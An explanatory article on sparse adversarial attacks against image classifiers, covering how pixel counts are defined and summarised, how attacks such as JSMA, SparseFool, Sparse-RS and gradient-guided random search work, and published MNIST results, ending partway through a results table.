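# How many pixels must change to flip an image classifier: counts on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

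## What is counted when k pixels flip a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "seven", "frog" or "fire engine". The best-studied classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large sets of labelled pictures. Many label more than nine in ten ordinary test pictures correctly, but someone trying to fool one can usually do so by changing the picture slightly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the term as an input that an adversary has designed to force a wrong output from a machine-learning system. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification.

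An attacker can try to fool an image classifier by shifting every pixel by an amount too small to see, or by changing only a few pixels to whatever colours mislead it most. The second method is called a sparse attack, and its size is the number of pixels changed. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as a test of how a model handles failing pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. The analogy is loose, because a sticker covers one connected area while a sparse attack can change pixels anywhere in the image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, treat connected patches as a separate problem.

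### Scores, margin and the formal problem

A network computes one score for each class, which the literature calls a logit, and the label is the class with the highest score. Let x be the image, y its correct label and s(x, c) the score of class c. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, c), with the maximum over all classes c ≠ y

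Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a score of 6.1 for "cat", 4.0 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is the cat score minus the highest other score, here 2.1. If an alteration lowers the cat score to 4.5 and raises the dog score to 4.8, the margin becomes −0.3 and the label changes to "dog". *Sparse-RS* and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a preprint on pixel attacks, both count an attack as successful when the margin is below zero. The margin is useful to an attacker because each changed pixel moves it a little, even before the label changes.

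Now write δ for the alteration, the new image minus the old one. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, state the problem in this form:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The "ℓ0 norm" of δ, written ‖δ‖₀, is the number of nonzero entries in δ. It is not a true norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. The first condition requires the classifier to give the new image a wrong label. The second keeps every entry of the new image between 0 (no brightness) and 1 (full brightness). The minimal count for that image on that model is the smallest ‖δ‖₀ among all δ that meet both conditions.

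The problem doesn't limit how much each pixel may change. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, defines ℓ0 as covering the number of altered pixels "but not the amount of perturbation". A grey pixel that goes from 0.50 to 0.51 counts the same as one that goes from black to white, so an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small, and the changed pixels tend to stand out as bright specks. Hiding the changes takes many more pixels. In one picture that Croce and Hein show, an unrestricted attack changes 0.04% of the pixels, while a version that limits each pixel to changes the eye will miss needs 2.7%.

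The minimum number of pixels is very hard to find exactly. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 positions, and a standard 24-bit file allows about 16.8 million colours at each, so changing a single pixel can produce some 17 billion different pictures. For five pixels, there are 9.3 trillion ways to choose the positions alone. Carlini and colleagues note that trying every possibility would often give the minimum in theory but is usually intractable in practice. Cinà and colleagues add that finding minimum-ℓ0 solutions is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the problem grows. Published counts therefore come from attacks, which are search procedures that find a small δ without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

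### Pixels and features

The formula leaves open what an "entry" is. A grey image has one number at each position. A colour image has three, for red, green and blue, and a paper may count positions or numbers. In what follows a pixel is one position with all its colour channels, and a feature is one number in the input. These are the sizes for the three collections of test pictures on which researchers report most pixel counts:

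| Dataset | Pictures | Size | Pixels | Features | One pixel as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey, 10 classes | 28×28 | 784 | 784 | 0.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour pictures, 10 classes | 32×32 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 0.098% |
| ImageNet | larger colour pictures, 1,000 classes | 224×224 | 50,176 | 150,528 | 0.002% |

The ImageNet figures hold for pictures that the experimenter has resized to 224×224, the usual input size in this literature.

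If a perturbation changes only the red value of one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, the red and blue values of a second, and all three channels of a third, it changes 3 pixels but 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 features. On MNIST the two counts always agree.

Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating two pixels as different if any of their three colour values differ. They do not consider a measure meaningful if it lets an attacker change one colour plane and not another, though they relax this rule when comparing their attack with others that count channels separately. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, follow the same convention, as do Croce and Hein, whose formula for colour images checks whether any channel has changed at each position. Cinà and colleagues count features, which are the individual input values. Every attack in their comparison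 changes these values independently, so on CIFAR-10 it can choose among 3,072 values rather than 1,024 pixels.

No fixed factor converts a feature count into a pixel count. A perturbation of 11 features in a colour image touches between 4 and 11 pixels, depending on how the changes cluster. If P is the smallest number of pixels that flips an image and F the smallest number of features, then P ≤ F ≤ 3P. The left side holds because F changed features lie in at most F pixels, and the right side because P changed pixels contain at most 3P changed features. The best perturbation for one count need not be the best for the other, because changing all three channels of a pixel adds one to the pixel count but three to the feature count. Croce and colleagues call the two settings "not directly comparable" and run their attack separately in each. On one robustly trained CIFAR-10 model (a model trained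 on adversarially changed images), the error under attack is 85.7% when up to 24 pixels can change and 63.4% when up to 24 features can change.

### What the attacker wants, knows and returns

The condition label(x + δ) ≠ y accepts any wrong label, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attack has to reach one particular wrong label t. Reaching t also satisfies the untargeted condition, so an image's minimal untargeted count equals its minimal targeted count for the easiest wrong class, and no targeted count can be lower. Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for a random class, the easiest class and the hardest class. On ImageNet they tried 100 random classes per image instead of all 1,000, to save time. Only their figure for the easiest class is comparable with an untargeted count. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) steer some runs toward a chosen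 class only to guide the search, and accept any wrong label found on the way.

Attacks also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attack has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which give the rate at which the margin changes with each feature. A black-box attack can only submit pictures and read the output. It is score-based if the output includes the class scores, which let it track the margin from one trial to the next, and decision-based if the output is only the label, which does not show how close a picture is to flipping.

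Access to the model affects what an attacker is likely to find, but not the minimal count, which is a property of the image and the model. Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, and not the reverse. This is true of the best possible attacker, who can always ignore the gradient. It is a less reliable guide to actual attack programs, because in Croce and colleagues' ImageNet comparisons, a score-based random search flipped more pictures than any white-box attack they tested.

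Finally, attacks differ in what they return. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest count on each image and returns a number. A fixed-budget attack takes a pixel budget k, searches for any wrong label within it, and returns success or failure. The number of pixels it changes does not estimate the minimum. *Sparse-RS* always changes all k pixels, so a success at k = 50 shows that 50 pixels suffice for that image, but three might have been enough. Testing a model at ten budgets takes ten runs of a fixed-budget attack, whereas one run of a minimum-norm attack covers every budget, as Croce and Hein point out. Cinà and colleagues turn their minimum-norm attack into a fixed-budget one by stopping it as soon as it finds a wrong label within k features.

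A success of either kind gives an upper bound on the image's minimal count, namely the number of pixels changed. Failing to flip the image doesn't prove that more pixels are needed, since a better search might have succeeded. Counts based on attacks are therefore either exact or too high, and every summary drawn from an attack makes the model look at least as robust as it is.

### From single images to one figure

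Minimal counts vary a great deal from picture to picture, and papers condense them into a few figures. An invented example shows how these relate. Suppose a model faces ten test images, and suppose we know their true minimal counts in pixels:

0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 9, 20, 60

A count of zero means that the model misclassifies the image before any pixel is changed, so the image already meets the condition in the formal problem. The model's accuracy on unmodified images is therefore 70%.

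Robust accuracy at k is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may change up to k pixels. Equivalently, it is the share of images whose minimal count exceeds k. Croce and Hein define the success rate at k over the correctly classified images only, as the share that the attack flips.

| Pixel budget k | Images still correct | Robust accuracy at k | Success rate at k (of 7) |
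|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 60% | 14% |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 43% |
| 5 | 3 | 30% | 57% |
| 9 | 2 | 20% | 71% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 86% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the last two columns, robust accuracy at k equals ordinary accuracy times (1 − success rate at k). At k = 5 that is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy and so includes images that were misclassified before any attack. At k = 5 the robust error is 70% and the success rate is 57%, so confusing the two misstates the attack's strength. Cinà and colleagues also report a success rate, but they assign already misclassified images a perturbation of zero, which counts them as successes at every budget. By that rule the success rate at k = 5 would be 70%.

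The same choice affects the median. Over all ten images the median is 3, midway between the two middle values of 2 and 4. Over the seven images that the model classifies correctly, it is 5. The median of 3 describes the model as a whole, mistakes included, while the median of 5 describes how many pixels it takes to flip a correct classification. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly for an altered one to count as adversarial. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) and *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) both include the mistakes as zeros. The choice hardly matters for a model that is 99% accurate, but it matters a lot for one that is 60% accurate. If mistakes count as zeros, a model that is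 wrong on more than half of its test images has a median of zero whatever the attack.

The mean over the seven correctly classified images is 101/7, or 14.4, nearly three times their median. Most of the difference comes from one image with a count of 60, which is more than the other six counts combined. Pixel counts often have a long tail like this, so a reader could mistake the mean and median of one experiment for results from quite different models.

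The mean has a worse defect when an attack fails on some images. Attacks often have a pixel limit; Croce and Hein stopped theirs at 50 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under that limit, the image with a count of 60 has no result. If the experimenter drops it, the mean over the remaining six images falls from 14.4 to 41/6, or 6.8, and the attack appears to need about half as many pixels even though it now fails on one image. A mean over successes is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

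The usual remedy is to record a failed run as infinite. That makes any mean infinite but leaves the median at 5 in this example, because the median only requires that the failed image fall in the upper half. If an attack fails on more than half of the images, however, the median is infinite as well. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, one older attack reached a wrong label on only 14.7% of the CIFAR-10 images for one robustly trained model, so its median there is infinite. Other attacks flipped every image on the same model, so the infinite median reflects a failure of that attack's search.

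Many papers plot robust accuracy against k, and readers can take the median directly from the curve. If misclassified images count as zero, the median is the budget at which the curve passes 50%, because half of the images have flipped by then. In the example, the curve is at 50% for k = 2 and k = 3 and drops to 40% at k = 4, so the median is midway between 2 and 4. The median over correctly classified images only is the budget at which the curve passes half of its starting height. The curve starts at 70%, half of which is 35%, and it falls from 40% to 30% at k = 5, which is the median of 5 found above.

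The same reading works on published figures. For an ordinary network on MNIST, Schott and colleagues report 99.1% accuracy without attack, a median of 9 pixels to flip an image, and 19% accuracy when the attacker may change up to 12 pixels. Accuracy therefore falls to about 50% at around 9 pixels and drops another thirty points by 12, so at least three in ten images must have counts between 9 and 12, as measured by the team's attacks.

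A median or a robust accuracy at one budget is only one point on that curve. A second model could have one image at 0 and the other nine at exactly 3 pixels. Its median would also be 3, but its robust accuracy would be 90% at k = 2 and 0% at k = 3, while the first model's is 50% at both. The second model would therefore look more robust than the first if the experimenter allowed two pixels, but less robust with three. Scionis and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves for this reason. They measured perturbations by Euclidean size instead of pixel count and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the rankings as the budget varied.

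## How do attacks search for the fewest pixels?

An attack has to choose which pixels to change and a colour for each. Several attacks simplify the choice of colour by trying only extreme values. A grey pixel becomes black or white, and a colour pixel takes one of the eight colours in which each channel is fully off or fully on (the corners of the colour cube). This reduces the options for each colour pixel from about 16.8 million to eight, but it can miss an image that only an intermediate colour would flip. Choosing the pixels is harder because there is no similar shortcut. There are 9.3 trillion ways to pick five pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and about 2.65 × 10²¹ in a 224×224 ImageNet image.

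Nor can an attack simply rank the pixels by their separate effects and take the top few, because the effect of one pixel depends on which others have changed. Here is an invented image in which only three pixels, A, B and C, affect the margin:

| Changed pixels | Margin |
|---|---|
| none | 2.0 |
| A | 0.8 |
| B, or C | 1.0 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.3 |
| B and C | −0.1 |
| A, B and C | −0.6 |

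The minimal count is 2, because changing B and C is enough to flip the classifier. An attack that always adds the pixel with the largest immediate effect starts with A. Adding B or C then leaves the margin at 0.3, so the attack changes all three pixels, for a count of 3. Croce and Hein warn of this weakness in any scheme that repeatedly picks the most effective change, since poor early choices spoil the result.

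Gradient descent, the standard method for other kinds of attack, is poorly suited to finding the fewest pixels. It lowers the margin in many small steps, moving the image back into the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside. This works best when the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed changes stays inside it. The region set by a pixel budget is not convex. With a budget of one pixel, an attacker may change pixel A or pixel B, but the average of those two changes alters both pixels by half as much and so exceeds the budget.

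An attack also can't reduce the pixel count by following its slope, because the slope is zero almost everywhere. Shrinking the change to a pixel from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves the count at 1, and the count falls to 0 only when the change disappears. Croce and colleagues blame this discrete structure for the poor estimates that projected gradient descent gives on pixel counts, although the method is accurate for some other measures of change. Another difficulty is that a gradient describes the effect of a small change, while a sparse attack may take a pixel from black to white in one step.

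### Growing a set of pixels, or shrinking one

Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in 2016. It starts with no changed features and adds them until the image gets a chosen wrong label. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every feature. From this table the attack works out two numbers for each pair of features, which Carlini and Wagner define as follows:

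α = the rise in the target class's score per unit increase in both features

β = the rise in all the other scores, added together, for the same increase

Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, the attack picks the one with the largest −α·β, to raise the target class's score and lower the others. It sets both features to an extreme value and, as *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) notes, removes them from the search. It then recomputes the Jacobian at the altered image and repeats until the label changes or the number of changes passes a limit. A mirror-image version lowers features instead of raising them.

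The attack works with pairs because the two conditions are "overly strict" for single features, according to *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018). Suppose feature p raises the target score by 3 but also raises the others by 1, while feature q lowers the target score by 0.5 and the others by 2. Neither feature meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, because its combined effect is α = 2.5 on the target score and β = −1 on the others.

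Searching over pairs takes so much computation that Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on ImageNet. They estimated that one step on a 299×299 colour image would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations. When they dropped the pair search, the attack's success fell sharply. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also describes the method as very slow, but reports a 97% success rate from changing 4.02% of the input features.

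JSMA's count can be too high for three reasons. It never removes a feature once added, so it would overcount in the example with A, B and C. It adds features two at a time, and one of them may contribute little or even lower the target score, as q does above. Its β also gives every other class equal weight, including classes with no chance of winning. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target score by 10 and the score of the least likely class by 15. JSMA does not increase that pixel, even though the least likely class is not an obstacle.

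Aiming for a chosen label also raises the count when another wrong label is easier to reach. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant that compares all classes and both directions of pixel change at every step and stops at any wrong label. This removes the excess caused by the choice of target, but not the excess from other sources. GreedyPixel, a 2025 attack, also builds up a set of pixels, but it adds them in a fixed order, determined by the gradient at the unaltered image.

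Carlini and Wagner's own attack runs the other way, starting with permission to change every pixel and withdrawing it step by step. Inside it is a second attack that looks for a change of small Euclidean length, the ℓ2 attack, which minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is the highest score of any other class minus the target's score, or zero once the target's score is the highest. The constant c sets how much the label matters relative to the size of the change. The search starts with a very low c, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until the ℓ2 attack succeeds.

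The ℓ2 attack usually changes many pixels slightly. To reduce the number, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack multiplies each pixel's change δᵢ by the gradient of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the pixel has contributed to reaching the target. It restores the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, freezes it, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining pixels. Each run starts from the previous solution to save time. When the ℓ2 attack can no longer reach the target, the ℓ0 attack returns the last successful set of pixels. Carlini and Wagner also tried ignoring the gradient and restoring the pixel with the smallest change, but this gave counts about 1.5 times as high.

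They describe the final set as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". Suppose the invented image has a fourth pixel, D, that flips the label on its own. If the attack starts from B, C and D and freezes D first, B and C remain. Changing only one of them doesn't flip the label, so the attack stops at 2 pixels, although the minimum is 1.

The ℓ2 objective makes such mistakes more likely because it favors small changes, while the pixel count ignores their size. The first solutions spread the change over hundreds of pixels, so a pixel that would be decisive at full white may change only slightly, and the attack may freeze it early. The search also stops when the ℓ2 attack fails, even though there may be a solution that gradient descent didn't find.

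### Replacing the count with something smoother

Removing pixels in this way takes many rounds of optimisation. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) saves time by replacing the count of changed pixels with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes. That sum has a slope the search can follow, and minimising it tends to concentrate the change in a few features.

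Suppose a linear classifier flips when 3r₁ + 2r₂ reaches 2.1, where r₁ and r₂ are the changes to two features. The solution with the smallest Euclidean length is roughly (0.48, 0.32), which changes both features. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0.7, 0), which changes only the first feature because each unit of change there has more effect.

A neural network isn't linear, but Modas and colleagues rely on earlier findings that its decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, is fairly flat close to ordinary images. SparseFool works in rounds:

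1. It runs DeepFool, a fast ℓ2 attack, to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. It computes the direction perpendicular to the boundary there, as the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score. This defines a flat approximation of the boundary.
3. It picks the feature with the largest weight in that direction and changes it by exactly the amount needed to reach the flat approximation. If the feature hits 0 or 1 first, it stays there and the attack moves on to the feature with the next largest weight.
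4. It checks the label. If the label is still correct, the next round starts from the altered image.

If the first feature in the example could rise by only 0.5, it would supply 1.5 of the required 2.1, and the second would have to rise by 0.3 to supply the rest. Modas and colleagues tested a simpler ℓ1 version of DeepFool that ignored the valid range. It fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but it succeeded on only 13% of images after they clipped the pixels to valid colours. A count from an attack that allows impossible brightnesses is therefore not an upper bound on the fewest pixels needed, because no real picture can achieve it.

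SparseFool keeps pixel values within the valid range, but it approximates the boundary as flat around a point reached by a small Euclidean change. A few large pixel changes may cross the boundary elsewhere, where the boundary runs in a different direction. Each extra round can then add features that a better first choice would have made unnecessary. The attack also has a setting, λ, that makes it aim past the estimated boundary. Values near 1 change fewer pixels but fail more often, while larger values succeed quickly but change more pixels. Modas and colleagues used 1 on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10, so the published counts depend partly on how they balanced fewer pixels against a higher success rate.

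Cinà and colleagues stay closer to the count itself in σ-zero. They replace it with a smooth formula:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), summed over all features, with σ = 0.001

An unchanged feature adds 0 to the sum. A change of 0.01 adds 0.09, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 1 adds 0.999. The sum is therefore close to the number of features with sizeable changes, and unlike the count, it has a slope.

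The attack minimizes this sum, divided by the number of features, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the label is correct and exactly 0 once it is wrong. Until the label flips, the loss mainly drives the search toward a wrong label. After that, only the smooth sum is left to minimize, so the search reduces the changes until the correct label returns. Cinà and colleagues run this alternating search for 1,000 steps and keep the successful change that alters the fewest features.

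The smooth formula leaves many tiny changes that never reach zero. In one test on a CIFAR-10 model, an attack with the formula alone changed a median of 3,004 of the 3,072 features, while the complete attack changed 32. The difference comes mostly from a projection, a step that sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, then rises a little after each step where the label is wrong and falls after each step where it is correct. These adjustments shrink as the run goes on. In one picture of a frog, the attack had changed 2,813 features while the label was still correct, 1,381 later, when the label was "chameleon", and 52 at the end.

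σ-zero can leave unnecessary changes in place because both its smooth formula and its threshold depend on the size of each feature's change. The slope of the smooth formula peaks at about 20 for a change near 0.018 and is only about 0.016 for a change of 0.5. The formula therefore does little to shrink a large change that has become useless, and the threshold may not rise far enough to remove it. On colour images, the attack may also change more pixels than necessary, because it minimises the number of changed features regardless of whether they share a pixel.

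Cinà and colleagues compare σ-zero with several older gradient attacks whose counts appear often in the literature. FMN takes gradient steps that need little computation, but it is designed for several measures of size and makes no special provision for the count. VFGA adds random noise to selected features. PDPGD uses relaxations of the count, which do not set the smallest changes exactly to zero. The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back toward the original.

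All of these look for the smallest change. An attacker can instead fix a budget of k pixels and search only within it. Croce and Hein's PGD₀ does this by taking a gradient step on the whole image, then finding the closest valid image that differs from the original in at most k pixels. It computes this projection exactly by ranking the pixels by how much of the step would be lost if each returned to its original colour, and keeping the changes to the top k. The search as a whole is still not exact, because a pixel outside the current set returns to its original colour after every step. To enter the set, its change from a single step must outrank a change that a current pixel has built up over many.

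Sparse-PGD, which Zhong and colleagues developed in 2024, separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. Each pixel has a continuous mask score, and the k pixels with the highest scores form the mask, the set of pixels that change. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the attack alternates between gradient steps on the mask scores and on the colours, and redraws the mask when progress stalls. One version updates the colours with a sparse gradient, limited to the mask, while the other uses the unprojected gradient, and neither version is stronger on every model.

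Sparse-PGD continues from the new image after every step, even if the margin has gone up. This lets it leave a poor set of pixels, but it can also lose a good one, and a misleading gradient can keep moving the search in the wrong direction.

### Searching with the model's outputs alone

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, use differential evolution, a method that needs no gradients and improves a population of candidate solutions through repeated competition. Each candidate for a one-pixel attack consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's coordinates and three for its red, green and blue values. A three-pixel attack needs fifteen numbers, and a five-pixel attack needs twenty-five.

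The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation it makes 400 new ones, each from three randomly chosen members of the current population:

new candidate = first + 0.5 × (second − third)

Each candidate lists a pixel's column, row, and red, green and blue values. For example, the attack might combine (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), (20, 8, 100, 140, 50) and (14, 16, 60, 100, 90). It adds half the difference between the second and third, (3, −4, 20, 20, −20), to the first. The new candidate is (13, 8, 220, 60, 70), a reddish pixel at column 13 and row 8. The attack tries it on the image and keeps it if it does better than the existing candidate with the same index. A better candidate gives the target class a higher probability on CIFAR-10, or the correct class a lower probability on ImageNet. The search runs for up to 100 generations.

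One run therefore needs up to 40,400 trials, counting the starting population. On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues ran the attack once for each of the nine wrong classes and counted the image as flipped if any run succeeded. Setting each of the 1,024 pixels to each of the eight corners of the colour cube would take only 8,192 trials. That check misses intermediate colours, but it tests every pixel, which the evolutionary search may not do. Adding and subtracting coordinates also helps most when neighbouring pixels have similar effects, which is not guaranteed.

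The attacker fixes the number of pixels before the search. To get a count for each image, Modas and colleagues ran the attack with one pixel, then two, and so on until it succeeded. Each failed run raised the count by at least one.

Croce and Hein's CornerSearch first tries every pixel at every corner and stops if one of these changes flips the label. Otherwise, it ranks the single-pixel changes by their effect on the scores, for each wrong class separately and for any wrong class, and draws random combinations from the top N of each ranking. It starts with pairs, then tries sets of three and larger sets until one flips the label or it reaches a limit. It draws higher-ranked changes more often, and with N = 100 it is 199 times as likely to draw the first as the last.

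Because each draw is independent, CornerSearch can still try B and C together even though A ranks first. It overestimates the minimum number of pixels when the best set includes a pixel that has little effect alone but a large effect combined with others, since that pixel may not rank in the top N. The first stage also takes many trials on large images, about 401,000 for a 224×224 image.

Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, does without a ranking and spends its trials on improving one set of pixels. For a budget of k pixels it works as follows:

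1. It picks k pixels at random and gives each a random corner colour.
2. It restores some of these pixels to their original colours, picks the same number of new pixels at random, and gives them random corner colours.
3. It runs the model on the new image. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the swap, and otherwise it goes back to the previous image.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the label flips or the trials run out, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the run goes on.

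On the invented image with k = 2, a search that starts with pixels A and B has a margin of 0.3. Replacing A with C lowers the margin to −0.1 and flips the label. An attack that only adds pixels could not have flipped it with two. Large swaps early in the search make quick progress, and smaller ones later refine a set that is already good. To count features instead of pixels, the attack treats a colour image as a grey one with three times as many positions.

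*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a calculation that explains how blind swaps can work at all. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels in an image are helpful, that each lowers the margin by the same amount, and that an attacker with a budget of 20 pixels needs 10 helpful ones. If the current set contains j of them, a random swap improves it when it removes one of the 20 − j useless pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels outside the set:

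chance of improvement = (20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

The chance that a trial finds a new helpful pixel is about 1 in 20 for the first and 1 in 45 for the tenth, so finding all ten takes about 300 trials on average. The attacker can collect them one at a time because the attack keeps each improvement. An attack that chose its sets without feedback would have to hit all ten at once, and would succeed at most once in about 70 million tries.

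By the same formula, if 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet picture are helpful, the expected number of trials for Sparse-RS rises to about 15,000, more than the 10,000 that Croce and colleagues allowed in most of their tests. An ImageNet picture may well have more than 50 helpful pixels, but blind swaps are clearly a hard way to search a large image with a small budget. A longer run doesn't always help, because the search can reach a set of pixels that no single swap improves, even though a better set exists.

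If the attacker sees only the label, even this method fails at first, because every altered image that keeps its correct label gives the same result and the attacker can't tell which changes helped. The usual solution is to start from an image that the model already misclassifies and gradually reduce the number of changed pixels. Croce and Hein mention attacks of this type, and SparseEvo is a decision-based example, meaning that it uses only the label. The starting image may differ from the original in every pixel. The attack restores some pixels to their original colours and checks the label. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps those pixels restored. Otherwise, it undoes the step and tries others.

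Such an attack starts with a valid upper bound, which can only improve. But a label that stays wrong doesn't show how much closer the image has come to the boundary, so a harmless restoration looks the same as one that takes the image almost all the way there. The attack can also get stuck, as Carlini and Wagner's method can. If it restores D before B and C, it stops with two pixels changed and never returns to the one that would have been enough. The remaining pixels also keep the colours of the starting picture, which may be far from the most damaging, unless the attack searches for better ones.

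### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

Gradient attacks and random searches tend to fail on different images, so the current standard test, Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), runs both. Also from Zhong and colleagues, it combines Sparse-RS with the two versions of Sparse-PGD. It runs each attack only on images that the earlier ones failed to flip, and counts an image as flipped if any of the three succeeds.

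An attack's computation is usually measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one image. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which by convention counts as two forward passes. At 10,000 steps each, the two versions of Sparse-PGD use 30,000 passes apiece and Sparse-RS uses 10,000, for a total of 70,000 on an image that none of them flips.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines whether one attack could do the same work. It treats every pixel attack as a repetition of two steps: proposing a new set of pixels and colours, and deciding whether to accept it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only improvements. The preprint's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts them only if the margin, measured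 by running the model, has fallen. It uses the gradient of the margin when the image is close to flipping, and otherwise the gradient of cross-entropy, another measure of how well the correct label fits.

GRS starts with k random pixels, like Sparse-RS, and improves the set through swaps. For each pixel outside the set, it uses the gradient to predict how much the margin would fall if the pixel took its best corner colour. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the margin's gradient in these channels is −1, 2 and 0.4. A negative gradient means that raising the channel lowers the margin, so the best corner colour is pure red, with red raised to 1 and green and blue lowered to 0. The predicted fall is 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.8. GRS similarly estimates how much each pixel already in the set contributes now.

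It then draws the pixels to add and the pixels to drop at random, favouring those with good predictions. Each pixel has weight exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its prediction exceeds the average, and the temperature T controls how strongly good predictions are favoured. Additions use T = 4, which makes a pixel with z = 3 about twice as likely to be drawn as an average one. Removals use T = 1, which would make it about twenty times as likely. The preprint uses a lower temperature for removals because the predictions for pixels already in the set were more reliable on the ImageNet models it measured.

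The gradient stays the same until the image changes, so after a failed swap the search would keep picking the same few pixels. To prevent this, GRS sets aside the pixels it has just tried and makes them available again after the next accepted swap, or earlier if candidates run short. It gives each new pixel the corner colour indicated by the gradient and does not adjust that colour further.

The acceptance rule matters most. When GRS accepted every proposal, as Sparse-PGD does, it failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the test images. With the rule, a bad gradient wastes trials but cannot move the search to a worse image. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, and a run of 10,000 steps takes 30,000 passes, less than half as many as the full ensemble.

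GRS shares some limits with the attacks it combines. It requires access to gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS against a model that returns only scores. It accepts only improvements, so it can get stuck on a set of pixels that is better than all its neighbours but doesn't flip the classifier. It also works with a fixed pixel budget, so finding the smallest successful budget between 1 and 64 pixels for a single image takes about six runs if the experimenter halves the range each time. If one of those runs fails by bad luck, the rest of the search can end up testing budgets that are too high.

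## How many pixels does it take on MNIST?

On an ordinary MNIST network, the better attacks flip half of the images by changing about 7 to 13 of the 784 pixels, or 0.9% to 1.7% of the picture. Early attacks changed more. JSMA, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), changed 32 pixels on average. Local search, which Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), needed about 18. It is a score-based attack that changes a few pixels per round and uses their effect to decide where to look next.

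These are the counts for networks with no special protection, in order of date:

| Source | Network (accuracy) | Attack | Success rate | Statistic | Pixels | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | LeNet | JSMA, all nine wrong digits as targets | 97.10% | mean | 32 | 4.02% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | convolutional network | their ℓ0 attack, easiest target | 100% | mean | 8.5 | 1.1% |
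| | same | same, average target | 100% | mean | 16 | 2.0% |
| | same | same, hardest target | 100% | mean | 33 | 4.2% |
| Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016 | separately trained network | local search | 91.39% | mean | 17.56 | 2.2% |
| Schott and colleagues, 2018 | convolutional network (99.1%) | Pointwise | failures count as infinite | median | 9 | 1.1% |
| Modas and colleagues, 2018 | LeNet (99.14%) | SparseFool | 99.93% | median | 13 | 1.66% |
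| | same | JSMA, random target | 95.73% | median | 38 | 4.85% |
| | same | extended one-pixel attack | 100% | median | 74 | 9.43% |
| Croce and Hein, 2019 | Network in Network (99.66%) | CornerSearch | 97.38% | median | 7 | 0.89% |
| | same | Pointwise | 92.35% | median | 8 | 1.0% |
| | same | SparseFool | 100% | median | 12 | 1.5% |
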